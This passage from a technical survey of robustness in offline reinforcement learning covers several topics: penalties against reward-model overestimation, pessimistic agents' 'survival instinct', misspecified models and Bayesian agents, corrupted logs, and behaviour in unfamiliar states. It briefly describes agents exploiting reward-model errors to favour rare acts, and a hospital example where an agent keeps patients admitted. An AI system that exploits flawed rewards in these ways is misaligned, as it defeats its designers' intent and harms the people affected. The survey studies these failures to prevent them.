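A chi-squared penalty takes a different approach and doesn't rely on disagreement. Suppose that the reward model's root-mean-square error is at most ε on answers drawn from the base model. By the argument used for the ball of rewards, the most by which it can overrate a new policy's advantage over the base model is

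ε × √( χ² divergence of the new policy from the base model )

The base model is the reference here, and its own penalty is zero. For a policy that always gives one particular answer, and an ε of 0.1, the figures are:

| Base probability of the answer | Kullback-Leibler divergence | χ² divergence | Largest overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 9 | 0.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 999 | 3.2 |
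| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 999,999 | 100 |

The possible error grows much faster than the Kullback-Leibler divergence, so a penalty based on that divergence can be strong enough for common answers but far too weak for rare ones. In the earlier example, training with a Kullback-Leibler penalty of weight 0.1 raised the probability of a 1-in-1,000 act to 96%. With a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the probability rises only to 0.6%. The two weights aren't directly comparable, but the chi-squared weight would have to fall to about 0.0005 before the act reached 96%. However, the chi-squared penalty applies equally to rare answers that really are excellent.

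### Good behaviour from the wrong rewards

The methods so far try to protect an agent from errors in its reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) found that offline agents sometimes do well even when the reward is entirely wrong. The experiments replaced the rewards in standard datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On many of these datasets the agents still behaved well. Some kept a hopping robot upright for longer than the policy that had collected the data, and a few outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

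Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms. Two, ATAC and PSPI, are provably pessimistic. The other three are CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past sequences and doesn't explicitly maximise return. The tasks included 15 robot locomotion datasets from D4RL and 15 robot arm tasks.

"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" attributes its results to the combination of pessimism and the data. Pessimism gives an agent a "survival instinct", a tendency to stay, over the long term, in situations that the data cover. Depending on the data, staying in those situations may require good behaviour.

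A grid world illustrates this. The agent should reach a key and avoid lava. When the data was collected, recording stopped whenever the agent touched lava, but an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps, the key gives a reward of 1 once, lava gives −1 once, and pessimistic value iteration counts every step with no data as −1. With the rewards negated, touching lava at step 5 gives 1 but leaves 15 unrecorded steps, for a total of −14. Going to the key gives −1 and leads only to steps that the data covers, each worth 0, for a total of −1. The agent therefore goes to the key, as it also does with zero or random rewards in Li and colleagues' own test. An agent that copied the data failed because it imitated the bad runs along with the good ones.

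The proof uses the same idea as reward robustness. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under every reward function that agrees with the given one on the data. One of these functions heavily penalizes leaving the data, so the agent has to stay within it. If every policy that stays within the data and does well under the wrong reward it was given is also nearly optimal under the true reward, the agent learns a nearly optimal policy. Li and colleagues call data with this property positively biased.

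Such a bias can arise when an optimal policy produced all the data, because the only way to stay within the data is then to act optimally. It can also arise when recording stops at each failure, because the longer records are then the better ones. The datasets for the hopping and walking robots mostly have this second bias, since an episode ends when the robot falls. Li and colleagues also removed the final transitions of those episodes before training on wrong rewards, so the data contained nothing about what follows a fall.

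The results varied with the bias in the data:

| Data | Result with wrong rewards |
|---|---|
| Hopper and walker data in which longer episodes are better | ATAC and PSPI generally did well; CQL and IQL did so only sometimes |
| Walker and half-cheetah, expert data | All five algorithms could reach expert level |
| Hopper and walker, data from many different policies | Generally worse than with the true reward |
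| Half-cheetah, other data, with all episodes equally long | Mostly no better than copying the data |

The robot-arm datasets have a related bias, because a successful attempt ends in a state treated as lasting forever, while a failed one times out. On these datasets, ATAC and PSPI with wrong rewards generally matched or beat copying, and they clearly beat it on tasks such as pushing an object and inserting a peg.

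Li and colleagues argue that the same tendency can make agents safe. They deleted every transition with a safety cost from Safety-Gymnasium datasets and ran ATAC and PSPI on the rest without any safety constraint. The agents did about as well as the best specialised method for each task and kept safety costs low, except on tasks that involve driving in circles. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, found that six methods trained on violation-free logs were nearly all unsafe. The tasks and algorithms differ, so the two sets of results can't be compared directly, but the six methods may have lacked strong pessimism about leaving the data.

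This doesn't mean that the agents had worked out the right goal. A reward of zero everywhere contains no information about the task, so the guidance must have come from whoever collected the data and decided when to stop recording. Where the data included many ways to keep going, as in the half-cheetah's mixture of medium and expert data, performance fell as the reward moved further from the true one. More varied data, which offline researchers usually want, can therefore make an agent more dependent on the right reward.

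The finding also affects how to read benchmark scores, because an algorithm may do well on the hopper by maximising reward or merely by staying close to data that happen to be favourable. Li and colleagues recommend testing algorithms with wrong rewards too. They estimate a dataset's bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the lowest return among three agents trained with wrong rewards. If the best achievable return is 100, the bias is 5 when the worst of these agents gets 80, and 1 when it gets 0.

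The bias can also encourage the wrong behaviour. Suppose a hospital's records stop when a patient recovers and goes home, and nothing in the data marks this as a good outcome. A very pessimistic agent then treats discharge as an unknown outcome, and may prefer treatments that keep patients in hospital, where the records continue. Li and colleagues warn that when the bias in the data conflicts with what the user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

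## When the true environment lies outside the uncertainty set

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the uncertainty set contains the true environment, but safety requires less. A policy's robust value is its lowest value under any model in the set, so the policy's true value can't fall below it if at least one model gives the policy a value no higher than the true one. The true model meets this condition for every policy, but a wrong model can meet it too.

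Suppose the operator of the machine considers only breakdown rates of 5% and 20%. If the true rate is 15%, neither model is right, but the floor holds because hard driving is worth 8.5 and its robust value is only 7.1. If the true rate is 25%, hard driving is worth 6.2 and the floor fails. This does the operator no harm, because gentle driving is worth 10 at any breakdown rate, so they choose it over hard driving's robust value of 7.1. The condition therefore has to hold only for the policy that the agent chooses. A designer can't count on it holding for that policy, because an agent that searches many policies for the highest robust value tends to find one whose value every model in the set overestimates.

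Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee that an agent performs well. For example, a set containing only one model, in which every policy is worth 0, satisfies it but gives the agent no reason to prefer one policy to another.

### How the floor drops as the models get worse

Suppose that no model in the set meets the condition exactly, but one model M has the correct rewards and, at every state and action, transition probabilities within total variation distance ε of the true ones. Rewards lie between 0 and R.

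In a single step, the error misplaces at most ε of probability. Every state is worth between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so the misplaced probability changes the discounted value of the next state by at most γεR/(1 − γ). The same error can recur at every step, and an error t steps away counts γᵗ as much. These weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so M overrates any policy by at most γεR/(1 − γ)². The robust value is never above M's value, and therefore

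true value ≥ robust value − γεR / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99 and rewards from 0 to 1, no policy is worth more than 100. An ε of 0.001 can cost up to 9.9 of that, and an ε of 0.01 up to 99, which makes the bound almost empty. As a share of the highest possible value, the possible loss is:

| γ | ε = 0.0001 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 9.9% | 99% |
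| 0.999 | 10% | 99.9% | no guarantee |

For small errors, the bound is close to the real loss. Suppose M describes a machine that earns 1 per step forever, but the real machine stops permanently with probability ε at each step. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the true value is 91.0 instead of 100, a loss of 9.0. With ε = 0.01, the loss is 49.7, as in the earlier comparison with reward errors, which is about half the bound. The loss of value also understates the danger, because at ε = 0.001 the machine loses only 9% of its discounted value but has a 63% chance of stopping within 1,000 steps.

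The bound also limits the loss from a radius that is too small. If the set contains all probabilities within total variation distance 0.020 of the nominal ones, and the true probabilities are 0.021 away, the closest model in the set is 0.001 from the true one, so ε is 0.001.

### How the truth drops out of the set

Each of these failures breaks a different assumption:

| What goes wrong | Assumption it breaks |
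|---|---|
| Conditions change after data collection | The log comes from the environment in which the policy will run |
| The log omits something that affects the outcome | The recorded state and the action determine the probabilities |
| The function class can't represent the true values | Realizability and, for many methods, Bellman completeness |
| The designer sets too small a radius | The true probabilities lie within the radius of the nominal ones |
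| The model gives a possible failure zero probability, or has no state for it | The model's support includes everything that can happen |

More data can bring the nominal model closer to the truth, which helps if the radius was too small, and may eventually include a failure missing from the log. But with hidden variables, more data can make the agent more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose the machine is sound on half of all steps and worn on the other half, and hard driving breaks it 2% of the time when it is sound and 30% when it is worn. The operators can hear the difference and drive hard only when the machine is sound, but the log doesn't record its condition. As the log grows, the plausible breakage rates for hard driving narrow around 2%, at which hard driving would be worth 16.9. A policy that always drives hard actually breaks the machine 16% of the time and is worth 8.2, less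 than the 10 from driving gently.

If the operators had chosen at random, a learner could have allowed for the hidden condition with importance sampling. This method averages the logged returns, giving more weight to episodes whose actions the new policy would have been more likely to take. Jiang and Xie point out that it works even when the recorded state is incomplete. However, the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If the log contains two actions equally often and the new policy is deterministic, 20 steps multiply the data required by 2²⁰, or about a million.

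A limited function class can mislead the agent in a similar way. Suppose a network can't distinguish a situation worth 10 from one worth 0, and 99% of the logged visits are to the first. It values both at 9.9, and more data only shrinks the error margin around that estimate. A policy that visits the two equally often averages 5.

The true environment can lie outside the class when it includes another learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) discusses two players who each learn about the other and assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that does well against the whole class may not belong to it. If both players use the same class and both do well, at least one of them faces an opponent whose strategy is outside the class. An agent that deals with people or other learning agents may be in this position however carefully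 its designers choose the class.

### When more data make a Bayesian agent less cautious

A Bayesian agent whose models are all wrong still becomes more certain as it sees more data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews results showing that, under fairly general conditions, the agent's beliefs concentrate on the model with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves this for model classes that a finite list of parameters can't describe. Of the agent's models, this one predicts the data best, but it may still lead to bad decisions.

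Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, gives an example with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The agent believes that the probability of heads is either 0.9 or 0.4. It can bet on each toss, winning or losing 1, or stay out:

| | Value if heads is 0.9 | Value if heads is 0.4 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet heads | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bet tails | −0.8 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
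| Stay out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lanzani uses the example to show that an ordinary Bayesian ends up betting tails and losing 0.2 per toss. A pessimist who starts with both models does better at first, because each bet has a negative worst case and so the agent doesn't bet. Although the set doesn't contain the true model, it is safe for every choice because for each choice it contains a model that is pessimistic enough.

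The 0.4 model fits a 60% coin better than the 0.9 model, and a typical toss multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.26. If the agent keeps only enough models to cover 95% of its belief, it drops the 0.9 model after about 13 tosses. The worst-case expected gain from betting tails is then 0.2 per toss, so the agent bets tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average from then on. Raising the coverage β from 0.95 to 0.9999999999 only delays this to about the hundredth toss.

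When two wrong models fit equally well, the agent can become sure of either. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* cites a 1966 result by Berk that the agent's beliefs can then alternate between the models forever. If a coin is fair and the two models put the probability of heads at 0.3 and 0.7, there is a 76% chance that the agent gives one model more than 95% probability after 100 tosses. After 10,000 tosses the chance is 98%, although the data favour neither model in the long run. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) recounts that, with infinitely many models, an agent can keep believing in bad models forever while switching from one bad model to another.

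Misspecification affects Cohen and Hutter's two main results differently. Their proof that the agent comes to match its mentor requires the true environment to be in the model class, because otherwise the predictions of the models in the top-β set need not become accurate. They consider this assumption innocuous for the class of all computable models, but it is harder to justify for a class small enough to use in practice.

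The theorem on precedent can still hold, because it needs only a model that is pessimistic enough. Suppose that every model in the class, not just the true one, has its own twin that predicts zero reward after event E and has at least a share c_E of the original's weight. Until E happens, models that predict zero reward after it make up at least c_E/(1 + c_E) of the agent's belief, whatever the true environment is. If 1 − β is no larger than that, the agent can't have dropped all of them, and the rest of the argument still holds. The agent with the coin had no such models. An agent with wrong models may also lose its reason not to light a fuse, because those models may not predict the explosion.

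Statisticians often slow a misspecified Bayesian's learning by raising each model's likelihood to a power w below 1. Suppose a faulty sensor writes every observation into the log four times. An agent that treats the copies as independent calculates error margins half as wide as they should be, and its 95% intervals contain the true value only about 67% of the time. Setting w to 1/4 corrects this. However, Jewson notes that a single w can't in general correct the uncertainty about several parameters at once. In the coin example, a w of 0.1 would only delay the bad bet, from about the 13th toss to about the 130th.

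### Larger sets and penalties for distance

A designer could instead forbid the agent to drop models. In the coin example, the agent would then stay out forever, giving up the 0.2 per toss that it could earn by betting heads. Larger sets generally lead agents to give up reward in this way, and Hansen and Marinacci (2016), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification*, warn that a decision maker who allows for too many ways of being wrong may find little of value to say. The designer can't freely choose the set's shape either. Grand-Clément and colleagues proved that only rectangular sets work with dynamic programming in general, so adding one scenario that affects several states usually means adding every combination of its parts.

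Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, propose a set without a sharp edge. Their criterion considers every probability distribution p, but makes it costly for the adversary to move far from the models in the set. In its simplest form, the value of an action is

the minimum over p of [ expected payoff under p + k × (Kullback-Leibler divergence of p from the nearest model) ]

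A smaller k represents more fear that all the models are wrong. As k goes to infinity, the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over the set. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues call this limit "misspecification neutral" because it assumes the set contains the true model.

Suppose that action A returns 100 unless it fails, when it returns 0, and that action B always returns 90. One model puts A's chance of failure at 1% and the other at 2%:

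| Criterion | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over the two models | 98 | 90 | A |
| Penalty with k = 50 | 94.0 | 90 | A |
| Penalty with k = 20 | 72.5 | 90 | B |

The formula implies that the true expected payoff is at least the criterion's value minus k times the divergence of the truth from the nearest model. If A fails 5% of the time, that divergence is 0.016, and with k = 50 the guarantee is 93.2. A's true value is 95, which is above this guarantee but below the ordinary worst case of 98.

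The floor holds only if the divergence is finite. If every model assigns A's failure a probability of zero, A keeps its value of 100 for any k, as it does with the Kullback-Leibler sets discussed earlier. The general form of the criterion also allows other distances, and one based on total variation would let the adversary use failures that the models rule out.

### Letting the data set the level of caution

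The formula doesn't tell anyone what k should be. Lanzani makes it depend on how well the models have explained the past. At each step, the agent compares its best model with the best distribution from a much broader family, and calculates how much better the latter explains the data, as an average log-likelihood ratio. It then sets k to a constant c divided by that average. (Lanzani's agent averages the penalised values over its models instead of using the nearest model, but this makes no difference once it believes in only one.)

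For the coin, the average settles at 0.081. With c = 0.1, k is about 1.2, and the agent rates a bet on tails at −0.19 and doesn't bet. If the coin really landed heads 40% of the time, the average would go to zero and k would grow without limit, so the agent would bet tails and earn its 0.2. Lanzani proves that, for a suitable c, the rule is safe, meaning that the agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below what it could guarantee against every outcome. The rule also does nearly as well as possible when one of the agent's models is right or almost right. The proof doesn't give a c that works for every problem. With c = 1, for example, the agent would rate tails at 0.16 and make the losing bet.

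The theorem also assumes that the models give positive probability to everything that can happen and that the same model fits best whatever the agent does. The second assumption excludes many bandit problems. The agent's behaviour may never settle, because a cautious action can produce data that the models explain well, which makes the agent bolder until a bolder action surprises it again. The main difficulty for an agent that faces traps is that it learns its models are wrong by being surprised. The agent with the coin could watch the tosses without betting, but an agent that has to pull a lever to test its model may be trapped by the first surprise.

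### Logs with corrupted records

Another group of methods deals with errors in the data. Offline researchers imagine an adversary who alters some of the logged rewards and transitions, and look for a policy that still performs well in the original environment. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, give less weight to samples about which the learner is more uncertain. In a linear MDP with d features and n episodes, the corruption then adds a loss of order

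ζ × d / n

where ζ is the total amount of corruption in the log. This matches a known lower limit. With 20 features and a total corruption of 100, the term is 0.2 for 10,000 episodes and 0.002 for a million, ignoring constants. If the adversary instead corrupts a fixed share of the episodes, ζ grows with n and the term doesn't shrink at all. The learner also has to know ζ, and the data have to cover a good policy.

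*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines ε as the share of the log that is corrupted. When the data cover only part of the state space, its bound on the loss grows as √ε instead of ε, so reducing the corruption from 4% to 1% only halves the part of the bound due to corruption. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) obtains a similar √ε term for learning from people's comparisons, again in linear MDPs, but tests its method only in a simulated grid world.

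These methods could help if a small part of the log came from before a machine was repaired, since the learner could treat those records as corrupt. They don't help if the machine changes after the log ends, because their guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the uncorrupted records.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making developed for AI safety, does not require a hypothesis to describe the environment completely. Its hypotheses can use credal sets, which are closed, convex sets of probability distributions. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives the example of a ball drawn from an urn, where a credal set can specify the lowest and highest probability of red without specifying an exact one.

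In Kosoy and Pathak's robust bandits, each hypothesis assigns a credal set to every arm, and on each round an adversary may choose any distribution within the true hypothesis's set. Suppose the true hypothesis is that arm 1's mean reward is at least 0.6 and arm 2's is between 0.2 and 0.9. The learner doesn't know this at the start, but has to approach the 0.6 per round it could guarantee if it did. The process that generates the rewards may be far too complicated for any hypothesis in the class to describe fully, as long as it stays within these limits. The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but a hypothesis that only sets limits is easier to get right than a complete description.

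A hypothesis can consist entirely of lower bounds, which is close to what safety requires. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes such hypotheses in a footnote on robust MDPs. They specify only that, for a recommended action in each state, the reward plus a score for the next state is at least some constant on average.

Kosoy and Pathak found an algorithm that learns efficiently in the special case where the arms and the outcomes each form a ball in Euclidean space, rewards are linear, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome. Its total regret over T rounds grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard. A simpler version of the algorithm, whose regret grows as T^(2/3), keeps a set of possible average outcomes for each arm and picks the arm with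 the best worst case. This set starts too small and grows when an observation falls outside it. The learner is therefore optimistic about anything it hasn't yet seen go wrong, which is acceptable in a bandit but dangerous near a trap.

### Tests with wrong priors and changed environments

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent and gave it two arms, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm could also return −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned no probability to being in a risky world and planned for the worse of the two kinds. The Bayesian agents in the table always took the action with the highest expected value:

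| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, correct prior | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, correct prior | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In the risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled that of choosing the worse arm 99 times. Both kinds of world were among its hypotheses, so the experiment tested protection against a wrong prior but not against a true environment outside the hypothesis set.

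The racing-car experiment by Zhang, Shi and colleagues comes closer to such a test. If the ordinary discount factor is 0.95, the adversary controlled only about 5% of steps, even for the most cautious policy. A car with weaker brakes ends up somewhere slightly different after every step in which it brakes. If the simulator has little randomness, such a car is far outside the set, and the bound on lost value is useless because ε is close to 1. The cautious policies still did better than the least cautious one, probably because the set contained failures worse than anything the altered cars did, but the evidence comes from a single simulated car.

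## How conservatively trained policies behave in unfamiliar states

A car whose brakes have weakened since training reaches positions and speeds that its training data never covered, and its policy has to choose actions there. Most penalties in offline reinforcement learning only discourage unfamiliar actions in familiar states, such as turning left at a junction where every logged driver went straight on. If the junction is flooded and no logged driver ever met a flood, the state itself is unfamiliar, and the log has no information about any action there, including going straight on. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) call the problem of unfamiliar states underexplored and say that it leads to uncontrolled behaviour once the policy runs.

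An agent can reach unfamiliar states without choosing to. Something may push it, it may start somewhere new, or its own small errors may add up.

### The penalty stops working when training ends

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the values of unfamiliar actions, but only at states in the dataset, and only during training. After training, a fixed network turns the numbers describing a state into an action. If those numbers are unlike any in the dataset, the network extrapolates and still produces an action. It has no built-in signal that would make the agent slow down or ask for help.

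A penalty on a state can discourage the agent from entering it, which is how the "survival instinct" of pessimistic agents works. Once the agent is in that state, however, a penalty that lowers the value of every action by the same amount doesn't change which action it takes.

*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) separates familiar from unfamiliar states quite cleanly in a maze experiment. Agents saw each maze from above and had to reach the exit. The log covered every location in the training mazes, so only the mazes were new at test time. After training on 200 mazes, a conservative agent solved 96% of them but only 23% of new ones, while an agent that ignored uncertainty solved 96% and 24%. With 1,000 training mazes, both agents solved 75% of the new ones. More varied data greatly improved performance in unfamiliar mazes, but pessimism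 made no measurable difference.

### Errors on the states an agent actually visits

In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) measured how far an agent's actions were from those of an expert policy in states from the training data, states from data held back from training, and states the agent reached in its own test runs. They trained agents offline on six tasks with mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand, then continued training them online, with eight training runs per task.

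In many of the tasks, the online training reduced errors only on the states that the agent visited. Errors on the other two sets often did not change while performance rose. The error on visited states was also the best predictor of performance. Park and colleagues conclude that offline methods may already be about as good as they can be on familiar states, and that very few control what happens on novel ones.

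The flat errors don't quite prove the first part, since online training concentrates on the states the agent visits and may not have changed the policy's actions in others. Distance from an expert's action is also an imperfect measure, because a different action can be just as good. And the agents used implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids unlogged actions without lowering their values, so the experiment didn't test CQL's penalty.

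Park and colleagues suggest collecting data from a wider range of states, even if the logged actions are worse. In their tests, adding noise to an expert's actions generally produced more useful data, because the noise took the expert to more places. They also propose two ways to improve the policy while it runs. The simpler one shifts each action in the direction that raises its estimated value:

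new action = action + β × (slope of Q with respect to the action)

where β sets the size of the shift. The other keeps training the policy on the states it meets. Both improved performance on many of the eight tasks tested, often by a lot. But they rely on a Q-function that stays fixed after offline training and is itself extrapolating in a new state. If its estimates are wrong there, the shift makes the agent follow them more closely.

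### Uneven pessimism can be worse than strong pessimism

Some researchers have blamed excessive pessimism for poor behaviour in new situations and recommended using as little pessimism as possible. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than its structure, meaning whether the pessimistic values keep the symmetries of the true values. For example, if turning a robot around doesn't change which action is best, it shouldn't change the penalties either.

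An uneven penalty can lead a robot to choose the worse action in a direction it wasn't trained on. Suppose the robot can face any direction, and that action A is always worth 1 and action B always 0.8. Its network trains only at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The log covers B well at 0° and 90°, so B keeps its value of 0.8 there. B is rare at 180° and 270°, where a penalty of 2 lowers its value to −1.2. The robot correctly prefers A in all four directions. But if the network fits these four values of B with the simplest smooth wave, its estimate of B peaks at about 1.21 at 45°, and the robot takes B there, even though none of the training values was too high. A penalty of 10 in all four training directions would instead give B an estimated value of −9.2 in every direction, and the robot would always take A.

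Weltevrede and colleagues prove general versions of both halves of this example for infinitely wide networks. If the values are symmetric and the gap between the best action and the rest is large enough, the policy is very likely to be optimal in the new situations, however strong the pessimism. They also construct problems in which mild but asymmetric pessimism is very likely to fail.

They then tested ordinary networks on a simulated two-joint arm whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits on the circle, at one of four positions in training and anywhere in testing. The networks learned from value tables that the researchers had made pessimistic by a chosen amount, the largest gap between a true value and its pessimistic version. Average returns over 50 training runs, where 1 is the best possible, were:

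| Largest gap | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

The last row has the most striking difference, but the asymmetric network also did badly in training there, so its test score doesn't measure generalisation alone. The row for a gap of 1 is a fairer comparison because both networks were perfect in training, and there only one did well in testing. Symmetric pessimism even helped, probably because it widened the gap between the best action and the others.

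In real offline learning, the penalties depend on what the log covers, and few logs are symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from a single shoulder position and added a loss that penalises the policy for giving different outputs when they rotate the scene by 90°. With data from a suboptimal policy, this raised the average test return from 0.32 to 0.85, while adding rotated copies of the data raised it to 0.61. CQL gave similar results. The evidence comes from one task, and the designer must know the symmetry in advance. Some unfamiliar states, such as a flooded junction, also aren't rotated versions of familiar ones.

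### Penalising unfamiliar states as well

Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extend CQL so that it also lowers values at states missing from the data. Their method, PessORL, adds to CQL's loss

ε × [average Q-value at unfamiliar states] − ε × [average Q-value at states in the data]

where the policy chooses the actions in both terms and ε sets the strength. To find unfamiliar states, it trains several models to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. It also gives more weight to states that look valuable. Of two equally unfamiliar states valued at 2 and 5, the second gets about 20 times the weight. The aim is to make the agent avoid unfamiliar states and head back towards familiar ones if it ends up in one.

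Their most relevant test used two mazes. The log held about 1,000 expert runs, all from the same start to the same goal, and the agents then had to reach that goal from random starting points. PessORL got the highest return in both mazes, in three training runs each. Li and colleagues also ran standard robot benchmarks, where the robots start much as they did in the data. A selection of the scores:

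| Dataset | Copying the data | CQL | PessORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 29.7 | 63.0 | 76.4 |
| Walker, medium-expert | 16.1 | 75.3 | 89.7 |
| Ant, medium | 83.4 | 51.3 | 85.3 |
| Ant, expert | 73.6 | 59.0 | 60.5 |
| Half-cheetah, expert | 94.2 | 80.2 | 71.3 |

PessORL beat CQL on most datasets, but it often did worse than copying the actions in the data when the data included expert runs. Li and colleagues attribute these weaker results to excessive conservatism. They add that disagreement between models may measure unfamiliarity imprecisely when states have many dimensions.

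PessORL's theoretical guarantees are weaker than its experimental results. Li and colleagues prove that its values are never above the true ones if there is no sampling error and ε/α stays below a limit, where α is the strength of CQL's own penalty. But the limit falls to zero if the new penalty covers any state that never occurs in the data, and those are the states it is meant for. Once they allow for sampling error, they claim the lower bound only for states and actions in the dataset, and say no bound is possible elsewhere. On tasks with continuous actions, the policy network still trains only on states in the data, so its behavior in an unfamiliar state is an extrapolation, even if the value network gives that state a low value.

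Other methods try to improve the extrapolation itself. Mao and colleagues train the agent to move from unfamiliar states to familiar ones with high value, and report that this makes it more robust to disturbances. Modhe, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Unseen State Augmentations*, train on artificial unseen states, but discard those where the uncertainty is too high to trust the estimates. *Diffusion Policies for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports a 167% improvement over a competing method in a navigation task where whole regions, including the one around the goal, were removed from the data. These methods may improve an agent's guesses, but the agent still acts on all of them.

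### Policies that change their minds while running

Ghosh and colleagues propose that an agent should learn from what happens after deployment. In one example, an agent has to leave a room with four doors, three of them locked, and a picture indicates which one is open. Suppose the agent is unsure how to read a new picture and gives the doors probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A policy that picks the most likely door based only on the current state will keep trying that door if it is locked, because the state hasn't changed, so it gets out half the time. An agent that remembers which doors it has tried, and picks the most likely of the rest, needs 1.75 attempts on average and never more than four.

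Pessimism doesn't solve this problem, because the usual pessimistic policy also depends only on the current state. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the best such policy can do far worse on average than one that adapts. Their method, APE-V, trains several value functions and a policy that takes a weight for each as extra input, with all weights starting equal. After each step, a value function's weight falls if its prediction doesn't match the reward and the next state's value. If two value functions' predictions are off by 0 and 2, their weights go from 50% each to about 98% and 2%.

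In the maze experiment, APE-V solved 31% of new mazes after training on 200, while the conservative agent solved 23%. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference no larger than the standard deviation between training runs. The gains were minor on standard robot benchmarks, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to a lack of clearly different hypotheses to choose between. Adapting also can't help much if none of the value functions is roughly right.

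The agent must also be able to recover from a wrong guess, as it can with a locked door but not with a trap. APE-V maximises the weighted average of its value functions, so it will try a risky action if that action's average is high enough.

In *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Ni, Jain and colleagues (2026) want to make this kind of adaptation the main purpose of offline training whenever the agent will keep learning afterwards. They warn that later learning may never rediscover a good action if offline training gives it almost no probability. They propose policies that remember what has happened, keep some probability on uncertain actions and correct their own errors. They think this is compatible with safety because an adaptive policy can still be risk-averse. That is plausible when the agent knows which actions are risky. But their approach keeps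 uncertain actions available to the agent, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent leaves them to a mentor.

### Networks that fall back on a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs became less familiar, the networks' outputs tended to approach a constant, often close to the best single prediction someone could make without seeing the input. They observed this on eight datasets of images and text, with three loss functions and several kinds of network. The finding contrasts with the reputation neural networks have for making confident and arbitrary predictions far from their training data.

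Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a trained network responds strongly only to the patterns it learned. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the output depends mostly on constants stored in the network. The tendency has exceptions, including images deliberately altered to fool the network, and they can't yet predict when it will hold.

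Sometimes this tendency alone is enough to make an agent cautious. Kang and colleagues built an image classifier that gets a reward of 1 for a correct label, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The network predicts the reward of each option, and the agent chooses the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common labels, any given label is correct a tenth of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5. An agent that falls back on these averages abstains, since 0 is better than −3.5. In tests on four datasets, the agent abstained more often as the images became stranger. A standard classifier, trained only to name the right label, almost never abstained and got much less reward on the strangest images.

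The agent was cautious because its training data included the rewards for wrong answers. But an offline log usually records the choices of competent people. If 98% of the log's labels are right, the average reward for a logged label is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.9. On unfamiliar inputs, the same network would predict a reward of 0.9 for labelling and 0 for abstaining, so the agent would label everything it didn't recognise.

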